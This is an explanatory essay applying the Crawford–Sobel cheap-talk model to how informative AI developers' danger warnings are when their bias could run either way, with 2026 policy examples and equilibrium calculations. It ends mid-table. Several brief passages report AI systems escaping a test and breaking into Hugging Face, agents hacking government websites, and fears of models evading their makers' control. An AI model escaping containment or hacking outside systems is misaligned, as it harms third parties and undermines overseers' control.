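# How informative are an AI developer's danger warnings when it could gain from alarm or from reassurance? The Crawford–Sobel model with a bias of unknown direction

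## Why it is unclear which way an AI developer leans

An AI developer that finishes a new system usually tells the public something about how dangerous it is. The developer has tested the system, so it knows more than anyone outside the company. It also has a stake in the response, because a government's level of alarm may determine whether it writes strict rules or none. Economists study this kind of advice with a model that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. In the model, an expert who knows the facts advises a listener who must act, and the two prefer somewhat different actions.

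Crawford and Sobel assumed that the listener knows which way the expert is biased, but people who listen to an AI developer mostly do not. A company may gain from calling its model dangerous, because the warning may impress investors and lead to rules that burden its rivals. It may also gain from calling the model safe enough, because it may then sell the model sooner and face fewer lawsuits. A developer's lean (called bias in the literature) is the gap between the precaution it wants and the precaution the danger warrants. An alarm-leaning developer wants more precaution than the danger warrants, and a reassurance-leaning developer wants less. In 2026, critics accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, of leaning in both directions, and one newspaper article included both accusations.

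### What a developer can gain from alarm

Critics who suspect that danger warnings are a sales pitch often cite GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the full version until November, citing the risk of misuse. John Thickstun of Cornell University told the Hindustan Times in July 2026 that OpenAI has run the same messaging campaign ever since, calling its technology dangerous because it wants people to conclude that the technology is powerful and "worthy of large investments, and privileged regulatory status". GPT-2 looks weak now, and the warning turned out to be excessive, but OpenAI may have made an honest mistake about a new kind of system. The episode alone is not enough to tell whether the warning was a mistake or a sales pitch.

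Investors had become a more pressing audience by 2026. AFP's report in The Star, *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, said that both companies had announced in early June that they had filed preliminary papers for a stock-market listing, and that both were sharpening their warnings about AI systems that design their own successors. Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, said in the report that the companies' talk of a possible slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing".

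Developers also make this charge against each other. In April Anthropic declined to release its model Claude Mythos to the public, saying it was too good at finding security holes, and instead gave access to eleven organisations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this fear-based marketing. According to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, he compared it to telling people that you have built a bomb and will sell them a shelter for $100 million. In the same interview he granted that some safety concerns are legitimate, and by September he was issuing warnings himself.

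A developer can also gain from regulation. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain regulation that would sideline its competitors, and AFP notes that the French AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued along similar lines. The reasoning is that audits and lawyers cost a small company a larger share of its revenue than a big one. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, described how big developers could sideline competitors without regulation. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press report of September 2026, he said that they can present themselves as the safest bet to investors and to suppliers of chips and computing power, and so deprive smaller competitors of funding, chips and computing power. "They're creating a wall or a moat within this sector,"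 he said. Rolfes was predicting the effect of the warnings and offered no evidence that anybody had planned it.

A developer might also gain the chance to help write the rules. Conrad Stosz used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal agency that already tests some of the companies' models. He told the AP that the companies are not asking for more oversight from that agency. They promise to set their own auditing terms and choose who evaluates them. Stosz now works at Transluce, an evaluation lab that has tested systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so he knows the subject well but has some stake in who does the evaluating. Anthropic responded that it has called for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused the training of its most advanced models.

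Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reports a further suspicion, that industry leaders want a slowdown because the race has become ruinously expensive and nobody can win it. This would be a purer case of leaning towards alarm than the moat, because a company that wanted to spend less would welcome limits on itself as well as on others, while one building a moat wants the burdens to fall on others.

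### What a developer can gain from reassurance

A developer earns nothing from a model that nobody may use, so it can gain by persuading officials that its model is safe enough. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report. By AFP's count, Anthropic and OpenAI were each releasing a new model every four to six weeks, so the suspension lasted about half a release cycle or more. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, made an accusation along these lines when he resigned in September and called for a pause in development to keep "superhuman" systems from eluding their makers' control.

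Altman has offered reassurance as well as warnings. On a podcast in August, he criticized the industry for dwelling on extinction and job losses and failing to explain AI's benefits (Free Press Journal, *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*). In October, he told Politico that the benefits justify accepting some harm and that OpenAI and Anthropic still differ on regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*).

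The largest organised push for lighter rules in 2026 came from companies with an interest in open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer cannot recall published weights. They answer that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', that outside researchers can find flaws in a model they can inspect, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. These are serious safety arguments, but they also support the signatories' interests. Shepard (2026), writing in Fortune, observed that open-weight models could spread AI more widely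 and so raise sales of chips from firms like Nvidia.

The companies missing from the launch also had interests at stake. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign at first. Lichtenberg (2026), also in Fortune, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had warned Washington about strong Chinese open models, which compete with the closed models both companies sell. Yet OpenAI had signed by the day after the launch, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. By 3 August the list had more than 270 names, including Google but not Anthropic.

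A developer that wants a waiver of liability for catastrophes does better if legislators think catastrophes unlikely, because a legislature that thought them likely would probably not grant the waiver. In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, under which the developer of a frontier model (one of the largest and most expensive to train) would not be liable if the model caused death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. According to a Wired article reposted on SoylentNews, the protection applied only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published reports on safety, security and transparency. OpenAI said the bill concentrates on the most serious harms, keeps the technology available and helps avoid a patchwork of state laws. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic opposed the bill and called it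 a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project also saw no reason why existing AI companies should face less liability.

Anyone trying to infer OpenAI's lean from its conduct in 2026 would have had to keep revising their estimate. It backed the liability shield in April, floated an international body that could slow frontier development in June, and signed the open-weights letter in July. In August, after its own models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, an AI safety law it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The warnings that the AP examined came in September, and the remark about accepting some harm came in October. The company may have learned something from the break-in and changed its mind about the danger, but outsiders would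 find that hard to distinguish from a change in its interests.

### Alarming words and lighter rules

Whether a developer's statements are alarming or reassuring may not show whether it wants strict or lax rules. Several critics argue that the 2026 warnings came from developers that want lax rules.

In Kayser-Bril (2026), *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that follows automated decision-making in Europe, argues that AI executives fend off regulation by warning of a future catastrophe, much as cigarette makers did in the 1950s by asking for more research. He says the warnings make present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and make the executives look like the only people able to manage their creations. His main example is the European Union's AI Act, which was still under negotiation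 in 2023. In September of that year Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in May. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed, and a few months later she pushed to water down much of the act. This order of events fits his thesis, but it would also fit a Commission that was responding to other pressures. Kayser-Bril himself thinks it more likely that executives noticed a useful story than that they agreed on one in secret.

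The AP reported related complaints from two former OpenAI employees. Sarah Shoker, who led the company's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk draws attention away from existing dangers, such as military systems that kill people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in 2024 because he feared that the technology was outrunning its makers' control, said that the companies' talk serves to "dissipate and redirect this political will that has built up". He thinks the danger is extreme and that the companies' warnings weaken the response to it. If he is right, the companies lean toward reassurance even though they sound alarmed. Marcus's remark about marketing partly fits this reading, because he described the marketing as an effort to address a public backlash against AI, and a company calms a backlash by appearing careful.

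Anthropic's draft of a federal law drew the same suspicion in October. According to the Reuters report in CNA, the bill would require developers to test frontier models and have them independently evaluated. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The bill would also override certain state laws. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) discussed the bill alongside the company's lobbying of Congress, on which it spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The blogger thezvi, who wants stronger rules, concluded in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable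 and Troubling* that Anthropic's policy team had put the company's business interests ahead of safety.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical. He called the bill pretty reasonable and more than other frontier developers have offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives. He also suggested that someone who takes safety seriously might still choose a weak shutdown power because they don't trust the current executive branch to use a stronger one responsibly. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft does not include everything the company would ultimately like to see in law, and that the company would revise the wording on state laws (quoted in thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). People who had read the same bill therefore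 disagreed over whether the developer behind it wanted more precaution or less.

### Whether the warnings are a corporate plot

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks the suspicion of the warnings is badly mistaken. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, October 2026), he lists the supposed motives for them (hype, distraction from present harms, and rules that shut out competitors), calls all these stories "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

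He begins with experts who have no commercial stake in AI. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning, both began warning the public in 2023, Hinton after resigning from Google. Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity.

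This is decent evidence that the danger is real, and it refutes the claim that the warnings are only sales talk. It is much weaker evidence of which way developers lean, because a company can want twice as much precaution as a real danger warrants, or half as much. The survey also covered AI in general, whereas a developer describing a particular model draws on tests that the surveyed academics have not seen. Their agreement that AI is risky therefore does not show whether the developer has slanted its account of that model.

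Alexander also argues that the leaders were worried before they had companies to promote. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity in 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he described on a podcast his fear of an arms race between developers, and hoped to make them cooperate. So the coming share sale did not create his beliefs. But a developer can lean one way for reasons other than money. Someone who has feared a catastrophe for thirteen years may want more precaution than the public would choose if it knew the same facts. For a listener trying to learn those facts, sincere overstatement is as much of a problem as overstatement made for profit. Amodei also has commercial interests now that he did not have in 2013, and these could pull him either way.

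In Alexander's history, OpenAI was divided between Amodei's safety faction and a business faction around Greg Brockman, the company's president, who by one colleague's account kept asking how to raise more money. The business side usually won. Alexander does not say so, but an outsider reading a statement from such a company would have had to guess which faction had written it.

The last of his replies is that the plots, if they were real, would be "incredibly dumb". This does not rule them out, since executives do sometimes try foolish things, but it bears more directly than his other replies on which way a developer leans, because it concerns what the warnings earn. If alarm costs a developer more than it brings in, greed does not make the developer lean towards alarm, and may make it lean the other way. The June suspension shows that a government's precautions can fall on a company that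 has been asking for precautions, although Reuters does not trace the suspension to anything Anthropic had said. Many AI companies also do not sound the alarm. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told President Trump that there has been excessive alarmism, and LeCun, who runs an AI company valued at $3 billion, says that he is not worried. If alarm were profitable for every AI company, one would expect them all to raise it. More likely the gain depends on what a company sells and whom it competes with, so the listener has to consider each company separately.

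The critics have mostly shown that the same companies have a motive to raise alarm and a motive to reassure. Nobody in the dispute has measured which is stronger.

### The game in plain words

Crawford and Sobel's model, adapted so that the listener is unsure which way the speaker leans, lets us work out how much the listener can learn. The two players are the developer and the public, meaning citizens and the regulators who act for them.

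The developer's AI model has a danger level from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as dangerous as possible). Only the developer learns the true level, and the public initially considers every value equally likely. The developer makes a statement, and the public then chooses a precaution from 0 (no restriction) to 1 (the strictest response). The public wants the precaution to equal the danger level, because too little leaves people exposed and too much gives up useful technology.

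The developer wants the precaution to equal the danger level plus its own lean. If the danger level is 0.5, an alarm-leaning developer with a lean of 0.1 wants a precaution of 0.6, and a reassurance-leaning developer with a lean of minus 0.1 wants 0.4. Both care about the truth to a degree, since both want more precaution for a more dangerous model. The public knows which leans are possible and how probable each one is, but it does not know which kind of developer is talking.

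The statement is cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it, so it matters only through what listeners believe. A sentence about danger in an executive's essay is usually cheap talk. OpenAI's pause in training is not, because pausing costs money. Nor is Transluce's discovery in September that OpenAI agents had hacked American and Australian government websites, because outsiders established it.

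The model uses one number for danger, so it leaves out the complaint that talk of future catastrophe crowds out present harms. It also uses one number for precaution, so it leaves out the case of a developer that wants to protect its market position through strict rules for its rivals and mild ones for itself. Anthropic's proposal in June to suspend frontier development worldwide, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead, shows how much that distinction can matter to a company. A developer's lean here therefore means whether, on balance, it would gain if the public responded a little more strictly than the danger warrants or a little less.

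Even so, the model captures the public's difficulty in interpreting warnings. If the public knew that a developer leaned towards alarm, it would discount each warning somewhat, and the developer, expecting this, would warn more loudly. Crawford and Sobel proved that when the lean is known, the developer's messages can convey only coarse information. If the public doesn't know which way the developer leans, it can't even tell whether to adjust a warning down or up.

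## A developer known to lean one way

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) solves the version of the game in which the public knows how a developer leans. For instance, everyone might know that a company gains from alarm and how much extra precaution it wants.

As before, every danger level θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the public chooses a precaution y after receiving the developer's message. The public's loss is (y − θ)², the squared gap between precaution and danger, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss. An alarm-leaning developer's loss is (y − θ − b)², where b is the size of its lean, and a reassurance-leaning developer's loss is (y − θ + b)². In the running example, b is 0.1.

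When the public hears a message, it works out which danger levels would have led the developer to send it. It then sets the precaution at the average of those levels, because the average minimises the expected squared gap. The two sides are in equilibrium when neither can gain by changing its own behaviour while the other's stays the same.

### Why full honesty fails

If the public believed an alarm-leaning developer's announcements of the exact danger level, a developer whose model has a danger level of 0.5 would announce 0.6, because it wants a precaution of 0.6. The public knows about the lean and could subtract 0.1 from every announcement, but then the developer would announce 0.7. With a larger discount, the developer would just exaggerate more. Changing the language doesn't help either, because if the public can work out the exact danger level from the developer's words, a developer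 at 0.5 can use the words that belong to 0.6.

With only two messages, the developer can no longer exaggerate by a small amount. Suppose the public chooses a precaution of 0.15 after a reassurance and 0.65 after a warning. If the danger level is 0.2, the developer wants a precaution of 0.3. Reassurance gets it 0.15 less than it wants and a warning gets it 0.35 more, so it reassures.

### Where the cut-offs fall

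The developer must be indifferent between two messages at the cut-off, the danger level where it switches from one to the other. If it preferred the warning there, it would also prefer the warning at slightly lower danger levels, so the cut-off would be lower. The developer cares only about how far the precaution is from the one it wants, so at a cut-off t, the precaution it wants, t + b, must lie halfway between the two precautions that the messages lead to.

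Let the interval of danger levels just below t have width ℓ, and let the interval just above have width ℓ′. The public responds to each message with the midpoint of its interval, which is t − ℓ/2 for the lower one and t + ℓ′/2 for the higher one. The point halfway between these precautions is t + (ℓ′ − ℓ)/4. Setting that equal to t + b gives

ℓ′ − ℓ = 4b.

So each interval is 4b wider than the one below it. This widening offsets the developer's temptation to exaggerate, because the higher message covers such a wide range of danger levels that it leads to a precaution well above what a developer near the cut-off wants.

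The widening also limits the number of messages. With N messages the widths are ℓ₁, ℓ₁ + 4b, ℓ₁ + 8b and so on, where ℓ₁ is the width of the lowest interval, and together they must fill the scale from 0 to 1:

Nℓ₁ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

With N messages and a lean of b, the lowest interval has a positive width only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. Two messages are therefore possible only if the lean is below 1/4, and three only if it is below 1/12, or about 0.083. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (Tang and Ogaku, 2025), a study of why people speak indirectly, gives the same thresholds.

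Once the lean reaches 1/4, the developer can convey nothing. Even if its model is completely harmless, it then wants a precaution of at least 0.25. The public would choose 0 if it knew the model was harmless and 0.5 if it learned nothing. Since 0.25 is halfway between these, a developer with any larger lean would rather leave the public ignorant than have it know the model is harmless, so it would never willingly send a low message.

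Crawford and Sobel proved, for a wide class of preferences and probabilities, that the developer talks in intervals in every equilibrium. Economists call this a partition equilibrium. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist. They gave a counterexample and a corrected proof, and the theorem still holds.

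### The running example and its mirror image

With a lean of 0.1, two messages are possible but three are not, because 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.1 is 0.4, which is below 1, while 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.1 is 1.2, which is above it. The higher interval must be 0.4 wider than the lower one, so the widths are 0.3 and 0.7 and the cut-off is at 0.3. The public responds with 0.15 to a reassurance and 0.65 to a warning. At the cut-off the developer wants 0.4, which is halfway between those responses, so it is indifferent between the two messages.

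For a reassurance-leaning developer, the same argument applies with the scale reversed. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, works through a version in which the expert wants a lower action than the listener does. Each interval is then narrower than the one below it by four times the size of the bias. With a lean of minus 0.1, the cut-off moves to 0.7.

| | Alarm-leaning (lean 0.1) | Reassurance-leaning (lean −0.1) |
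|---|---|---|
| Danger levels at which it reassures | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.7 |
| Precaution after a reassurance | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Danger levels at which it warns | 0.3 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 |
| Precaution after a warning | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Expected loss to the public | 0.031 | 0.031 |

A developer that leans toward alarm, such as a company that wants strict rules, warns at 70% of danger levels, so its warning is vague. Its reassurance is precise, because it calls its model mild only when the danger is low. A developer that leans toward reassurance gives it for everything from harmless to fairly dangerous models, so only its warning is precise.

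In the model, a critic who is sure that a company's warnings are a sales pitch should ignore them only if the lean is 1/4 or more. With a lean of 0.1, a warning still justifies raising the precaution from 0.5, the best choice for someone who has heard nothing, to 0.65. Someone equally sure that the company leans towards reassurance should raise it to 0.85 on hearing the same warning.

The wording of messages makes no difference in the model. Dean remarks that the sender could use the names of football teams. An alarm-leaning developer may call its AI model "catastrophic" at every danger level above 0.3, and a public that knows its habits will take the word to mean "somewhere above 0.3".

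### How much the public learns

If a message narrows the danger level down to an interval of width ℓ, the average squared gap that remains is ℓ²/12. The danger level falls in that interval with probability ℓ, so the interval adds ℓ³/12 to the expected loss. Adding up the intervals and simplifying gives

expected loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the loss the public would suffer if N messages divided the scale equally. The second is the extra loss because the lean makes the intervals unequal. In the running example the two terms are 0.0208 and 0.01, for a total of about 0.031. A public that heard nothing would have an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083, so the developer's choice between two messages reduces the expected loss by a little over 60%.

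*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on AI models and includes exact solutions for several leans. The table below gives its values for leans of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. The rows for 0.10 and 0.25 come from the formulas above, which also reproduce all four published losses.

| Lean b | Messages | Widths of the intervals, from the least dangerous up | Expected loss |
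|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | from 0.023 up to 0.263, in steps of 0.04 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.170, 0.330, 0.490 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.333, 0.653 | 0.0263 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.300, 0.700 | 0.0308 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260, 0.740 | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.0833 |

The number of messages is a rough and sometimes misleading guide to how much the public learns. A developer with a lean of 0.08 has three messages and one with a lean of 0.10 has two, but the lowest of the three covers only about 1% of the scale. If the developer with a lean of 0.08 used only two messages, the public's expected loss would rise only slightly, from 0.0263 to 0.0272.

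The lean also hurts the developer. Its expected loss is the public's loss plus b², which comes to 0.041 in the running example. If it could commit to complete honesty, the public would always match the precaution to the danger and the developer would lose only b², or 0.01. The developer doesn't get the extra precaution it wants, either. The public chooses 0.15 three times in ten and 0.65 seven times in ten, which averages 0.5, the same as the average danger level. So if the public knows that a company leans towards alarm, the lean makes policy less accurate without making it stricter on average. The company still can't stop exaggerating, because if the public began to take its word for exact danger levels, the company would want to exaggerate again.

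By this arithmetic, the public would do better to let the developer set the precaution itself. The precaution would be too high by at most 0.1, and the public's loss would be at most 0.01, against 0.031 when it listens to the developer and then decides for itself. This supports self-regulation only if the developer's lean is small. If a developer with a lean of 0.5 chose the precaution, the public would do worse than if it had ignored the developer.

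### Why economists study the most informative equilibrium

The formulas give the largest number of messages possible in equilibrium, but the developer and the public may use fewer. If the public ignores everything the developer says, the developer has no reason to choose its words carefully, and if the developer chooses its words at random, the public is right to ignore them. This babbling equilibrium, which is equivalent to having a single message, always exists. There is also one equilibrium for each larger number of messages up to the maximum, so there are two equilibria in total when the lean is 0.1 and seven when it is 0.01.

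Economists usually pick the equilibrium with the most messages. One reason is that, before the developer learns the danger level, both sides expect to do better with more messages, as Sobel (2007) notes in the slides *Cheap Talk*. In the running example, the developer's expected loss falls from 0.093 under babbling to 0.041 with two messages.

Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, don't find this reason compelling, because the developer speaks after learning the danger level and may by then prefer babbling. At a danger level of 0.4, the developer wants a precaution of 0.5. A public that ignores the developer will choose exactly that, whereas in the two-message equilibrium the developer would have to warn and would get 0.65. In the running example, developers prefer babbling at danger levels between about 0.23 and 0.48, a quarter of the scale.

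Chen and colleagues propose a different test, which they call "no incentive to separate". An equilibrium passes if the developer of a harmless model does at least as well in it as it would if the public knew the model was harmless. With a lean of 0.1, this developer wants a precaution of 0.1. If the public knew the truth it would choose 0, which is 0.1 too low for the developer. Under babbling the public chooses 0.5, which is 0.4 too high, so the developer would prefer the public to know the truth, and babbling fails. In the two-message equilibrium the public chooses 0.15, which is only 0.05 too high, so this equilibrium passes. Chen and colleagues prove that in a family of games that includes this one, only the equilibrium with the most messages passes. For an expert who leans downwards, they apply the test to the opposite extreme, which here is the developer of the most dangerous model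 possible.

Chen and colleagues defend the test by arguing that babbling depends on there being no penalty for lying and on everyone being perfectly strategic. In one version of the model, they add a small chance that the speaker simply tells the truth and a small chance that the listener simply believes it. In another, they add a small penalty for lying. As these additions shrink to nothing, only equilibria that pass the test remain. The proofs cover only equilibria in which a developer never describes a more dangerous model in milder terms than a less dangerous one, which seems a reasonable restriction for danger warnings. In *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) also restrict players to strategies that preserve this order, and show that the two sides reach the same equilibrium if each keeps adjusting to what the other has been doing.

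An equilibrium fails an older test, which the economist Joseph Farrell proposed in 1993, if some developers could gain by saying something new that the public would have good reason to believe. The two-message equilibrium fails it. Suppose a developer says, "This is not our usual warning; the danger is above 0.63." If the public believes it, the precaution rises from 0.65 to about 0.82. Developers with a danger level above 0.63 prefer the higher precaution and those below do not, so the claim is true of exactly those who would want to make it. But if the stronger warning caught on, the ordinary one would come to mean a danger level between 0.3 and 0.63. The public would then respond to it more mildly, and developers just below 0.63 would start to use the stronger one. No three-message equilibrium exists with a lean of 0.1, so the new set of warnings would not last either. Chen and colleagues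 consider Farrell's test too demanding because no equilibrium of this game passes it when the game has more than one. The failure could also mean that the two-message outcome describes how much a known alarm-leaner can convey once the public and the developer have settled on what its warnings mean, which may take a while.

### What people do when they know the lean

Economists have tested the model in laboratories, where they can set the lean and tell everyone what it is. For *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003, published 2006) recruited students, mostly undergraduates, at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, a computer drew a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and showed it to a sender, who sent a message about it to a receiver. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most if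 the action matched the number, and senders earned most if the action exceeded it by 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4, depending on the round. Both players knew that amount, and no two people were paired more than once.

The results matched the main prediction that messages reveal less when the sender's lean is larger. But whenever the most informative equilibrium fell short of full honesty, senders revealed more than it allows. The table gives correlations, where 1 means that two numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

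| Sender's lean | Secret number and message: predicted | Actual | Secret number and action: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

With a lean of 4, the only equilibrium is babbling, yet the messages carried information. When senders said "5", the secret number averaged 3.25, so senders typically exaggerated but did not choose their messages at random. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, later found similar behaviour among Taiwanese subjects.

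The extra information that senders revealed did receivers little good. With leans of 1.2 and 2, receivers' actions followed the secret number slightly less closely than the model predicts, even though the messages followed it more closely. With a lean of 4, receivers earned an average of 65.8 points a round, less than the 71.6 they could have expected by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. Senders earned 36.9, more than the predicted 29.5. A careful receiver could have used the information in the messages, but many receivers trusted them too much, and the senders gained from it. The public might also trust a developer's statements too much, even when it knows which way the developer leans.

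Cai and Wang explain this by differences in how far ahead people think. Some senders always told the truth, and some receivers always believed what they heard. More calculating senders named the action they wanted, and more calculating receivers subtracted the lean from what they heard. About three-quarters of the subjects fitted one of these types or a more sophisticated one. They found no clear sign that people moved towards equilibrium with practice over a session of 31 rounds.

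*Preferences vs. strategic thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) reports an experiment designed to separate two explanations for truth-telling: a dislike of lying and differences in strategic thinking. The vast majority of the truthful messages that subjects sent in the strategic game were also the best replies to what they believed about the other side. Truth-telling of this kind is strategic, and a company's communications staff could tell the truth for the same reason if they expected to be believed.

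The laboratory results therefore confirm that a larger lean means less information. They also suggest that the equilibrium loss is a fair first estimate of how well the public will do, since average payoffs were close to the predicted ones for most of the leans. They give much less support to the prediction that the speaker carefully sorts the truth into intervals.

### Language models as the advisers

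In June 2026 Hasani Balyani and colleagues had AI models play the expert. They told each model the state of the world (a number between 0 and 1), its own lean and the payoff rule, and asked for one short message. They used leans of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, and collected 39,569 replies from eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They left one of them, Llama-3.3-70B, out of the pooled results because it broke the required format too often.

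By default, the models announced the true number plus their lean instead of sending coarse messages, so a model with a lean of 0.12 that saw 0.50 would say 0.62. At that lean, by the researchers' measure, the messages carried about 82% of the information that a completely honest sender would convey, compared with 18% in the most informative equilibrium. Telling a model to maximise its own payoff, or telling it that honesty mattered, made almost no difference.

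The researchers then told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has. The four models trained to reason step by step named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the lean, and the other four almost never did. The researchers caution that a model might have remembered the formula from its training data.

This is weak evidence about how an AI developer would behave, or even about how these models would behave with something at stake. The researchers fitted the receiver, a statistical program, to each model's messages afterwards, so it learned the size of the exaggeration and removed it. Against such a receiver, a model that reveals everything loses only b², while a model that follows the equilibrium loses b² plus the receiver's loss. Being vague would therefore have increased the models' losses, and the researchers say their results don't show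 what the models would do where vagueness would benefit them.

The constant that the models add is harmless only because the receiver can work out what to subtract. If an adviser with a lean of 0.1 in an unknown direction announces 0.6, the truth could be 0.5 or 0.7.

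## A developer that is either unbiased or alarm-leaning

Many people who argue about an AI developer's warnings disagree over whether the company wants what the public wants or profits from alarm. A listener who finds both views plausible doesn't know whether to discount the warnings at all. In the running example, this listener assigns equal probability to a lean of 0, which makes the developer unbiased, and a lean of 0.1 toward alarm.

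Investors have the same doubt about analysts who recommend shares. An analyst may want investors to value a company correctly, or may gain if they value it too highly. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, modelled an investor who can't tell which kind of analyst is writing. They found that any doubt about the analyst's motives makes full honesty impossible. Broad ratings like those brokerages use then arise without anybody imposing them. An unbiased analyst can credibly convey bad news about a company under certain conditions, but can never credibly convey good news.

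In that last result, good news about a share is suspect because a biased analyst would want to spread it. If people suspect an AI developer of wanting alarm, its warnings are suspect for the same reason, so a warning corresponds to "buy" and a reassurance to "sell". The public can then believe some reassurances, but it can't fully believe the developer's warnings.

### Why an unbiased developer exaggerates too

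Suppose the public starts by taking every announcement literally. An unbiased developer announces the true danger level, and an alarm-leaning one adds 0.1. Once the public notices this, it infers from an announcement of 0.6 that the true level is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.6, so it chooses a precaution of 0.55.

An unbiased developer with a danger level of 0.6 now gets less precaution than it wants, and less than the public would want if it knew the facts. To get 0.6, the developer has to announce 0.65. It has the same aims as the public, but it exaggerates because the public applies a discount meant partly for an alarm-leaning developer. The alarm-leaning developer also raises its announcements by 0.05, and the exaggeration escalates as it does when the lean is known.

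Here too, communication is in equilibrium only when the messages are coarse. A developer switches from one message to the next at the danger level where the precaution it wants is halfway between the precautions the two messages lead to. With two messages, the unbiased developer switches when the danger level equals that halfway point, t. The alarm-leaning developer wants 0.1 more precaution at every danger level, so it switches at t − 0.1.

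A reassurance therefore comes either from an unbiased developer with a danger level between 0 and t or from an alarm-leaning one between 0 and t − 0.1. The average danger level across both ranges is

precaution after a reassurance = [t² + (t − 0.1)²] / [2(2t − 0.1)].

The same reasoning for the ranges above the cut-offs gives

precaution after a warning = [2 − t² − (t − 0.1)²] / [2(2.1 − 2t)].

These two precautions must average t, which happens when t is about 0.451. The alarm-leaning developer's cut-off is then 0.351. The public chooses 0.204 after a reassurance and 0.698 after a warning, and its expected loss is 0.0245.

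That is better than the 0.031 the public loses when it knows that the lean is 0.1, but the doubt still hurts the public if the developer is unbiased. The public's average loss is then 0.022, even though the developer knows the exact danger level and would reveal it if the public would believe it. If the developer is alarm-leaning, the average loss is 0.027.

### How many messages survive

Both kinds of developer can also share three messages:

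| Message | Unbiased developer sends it at | Alarm-leaning developer sends it at | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
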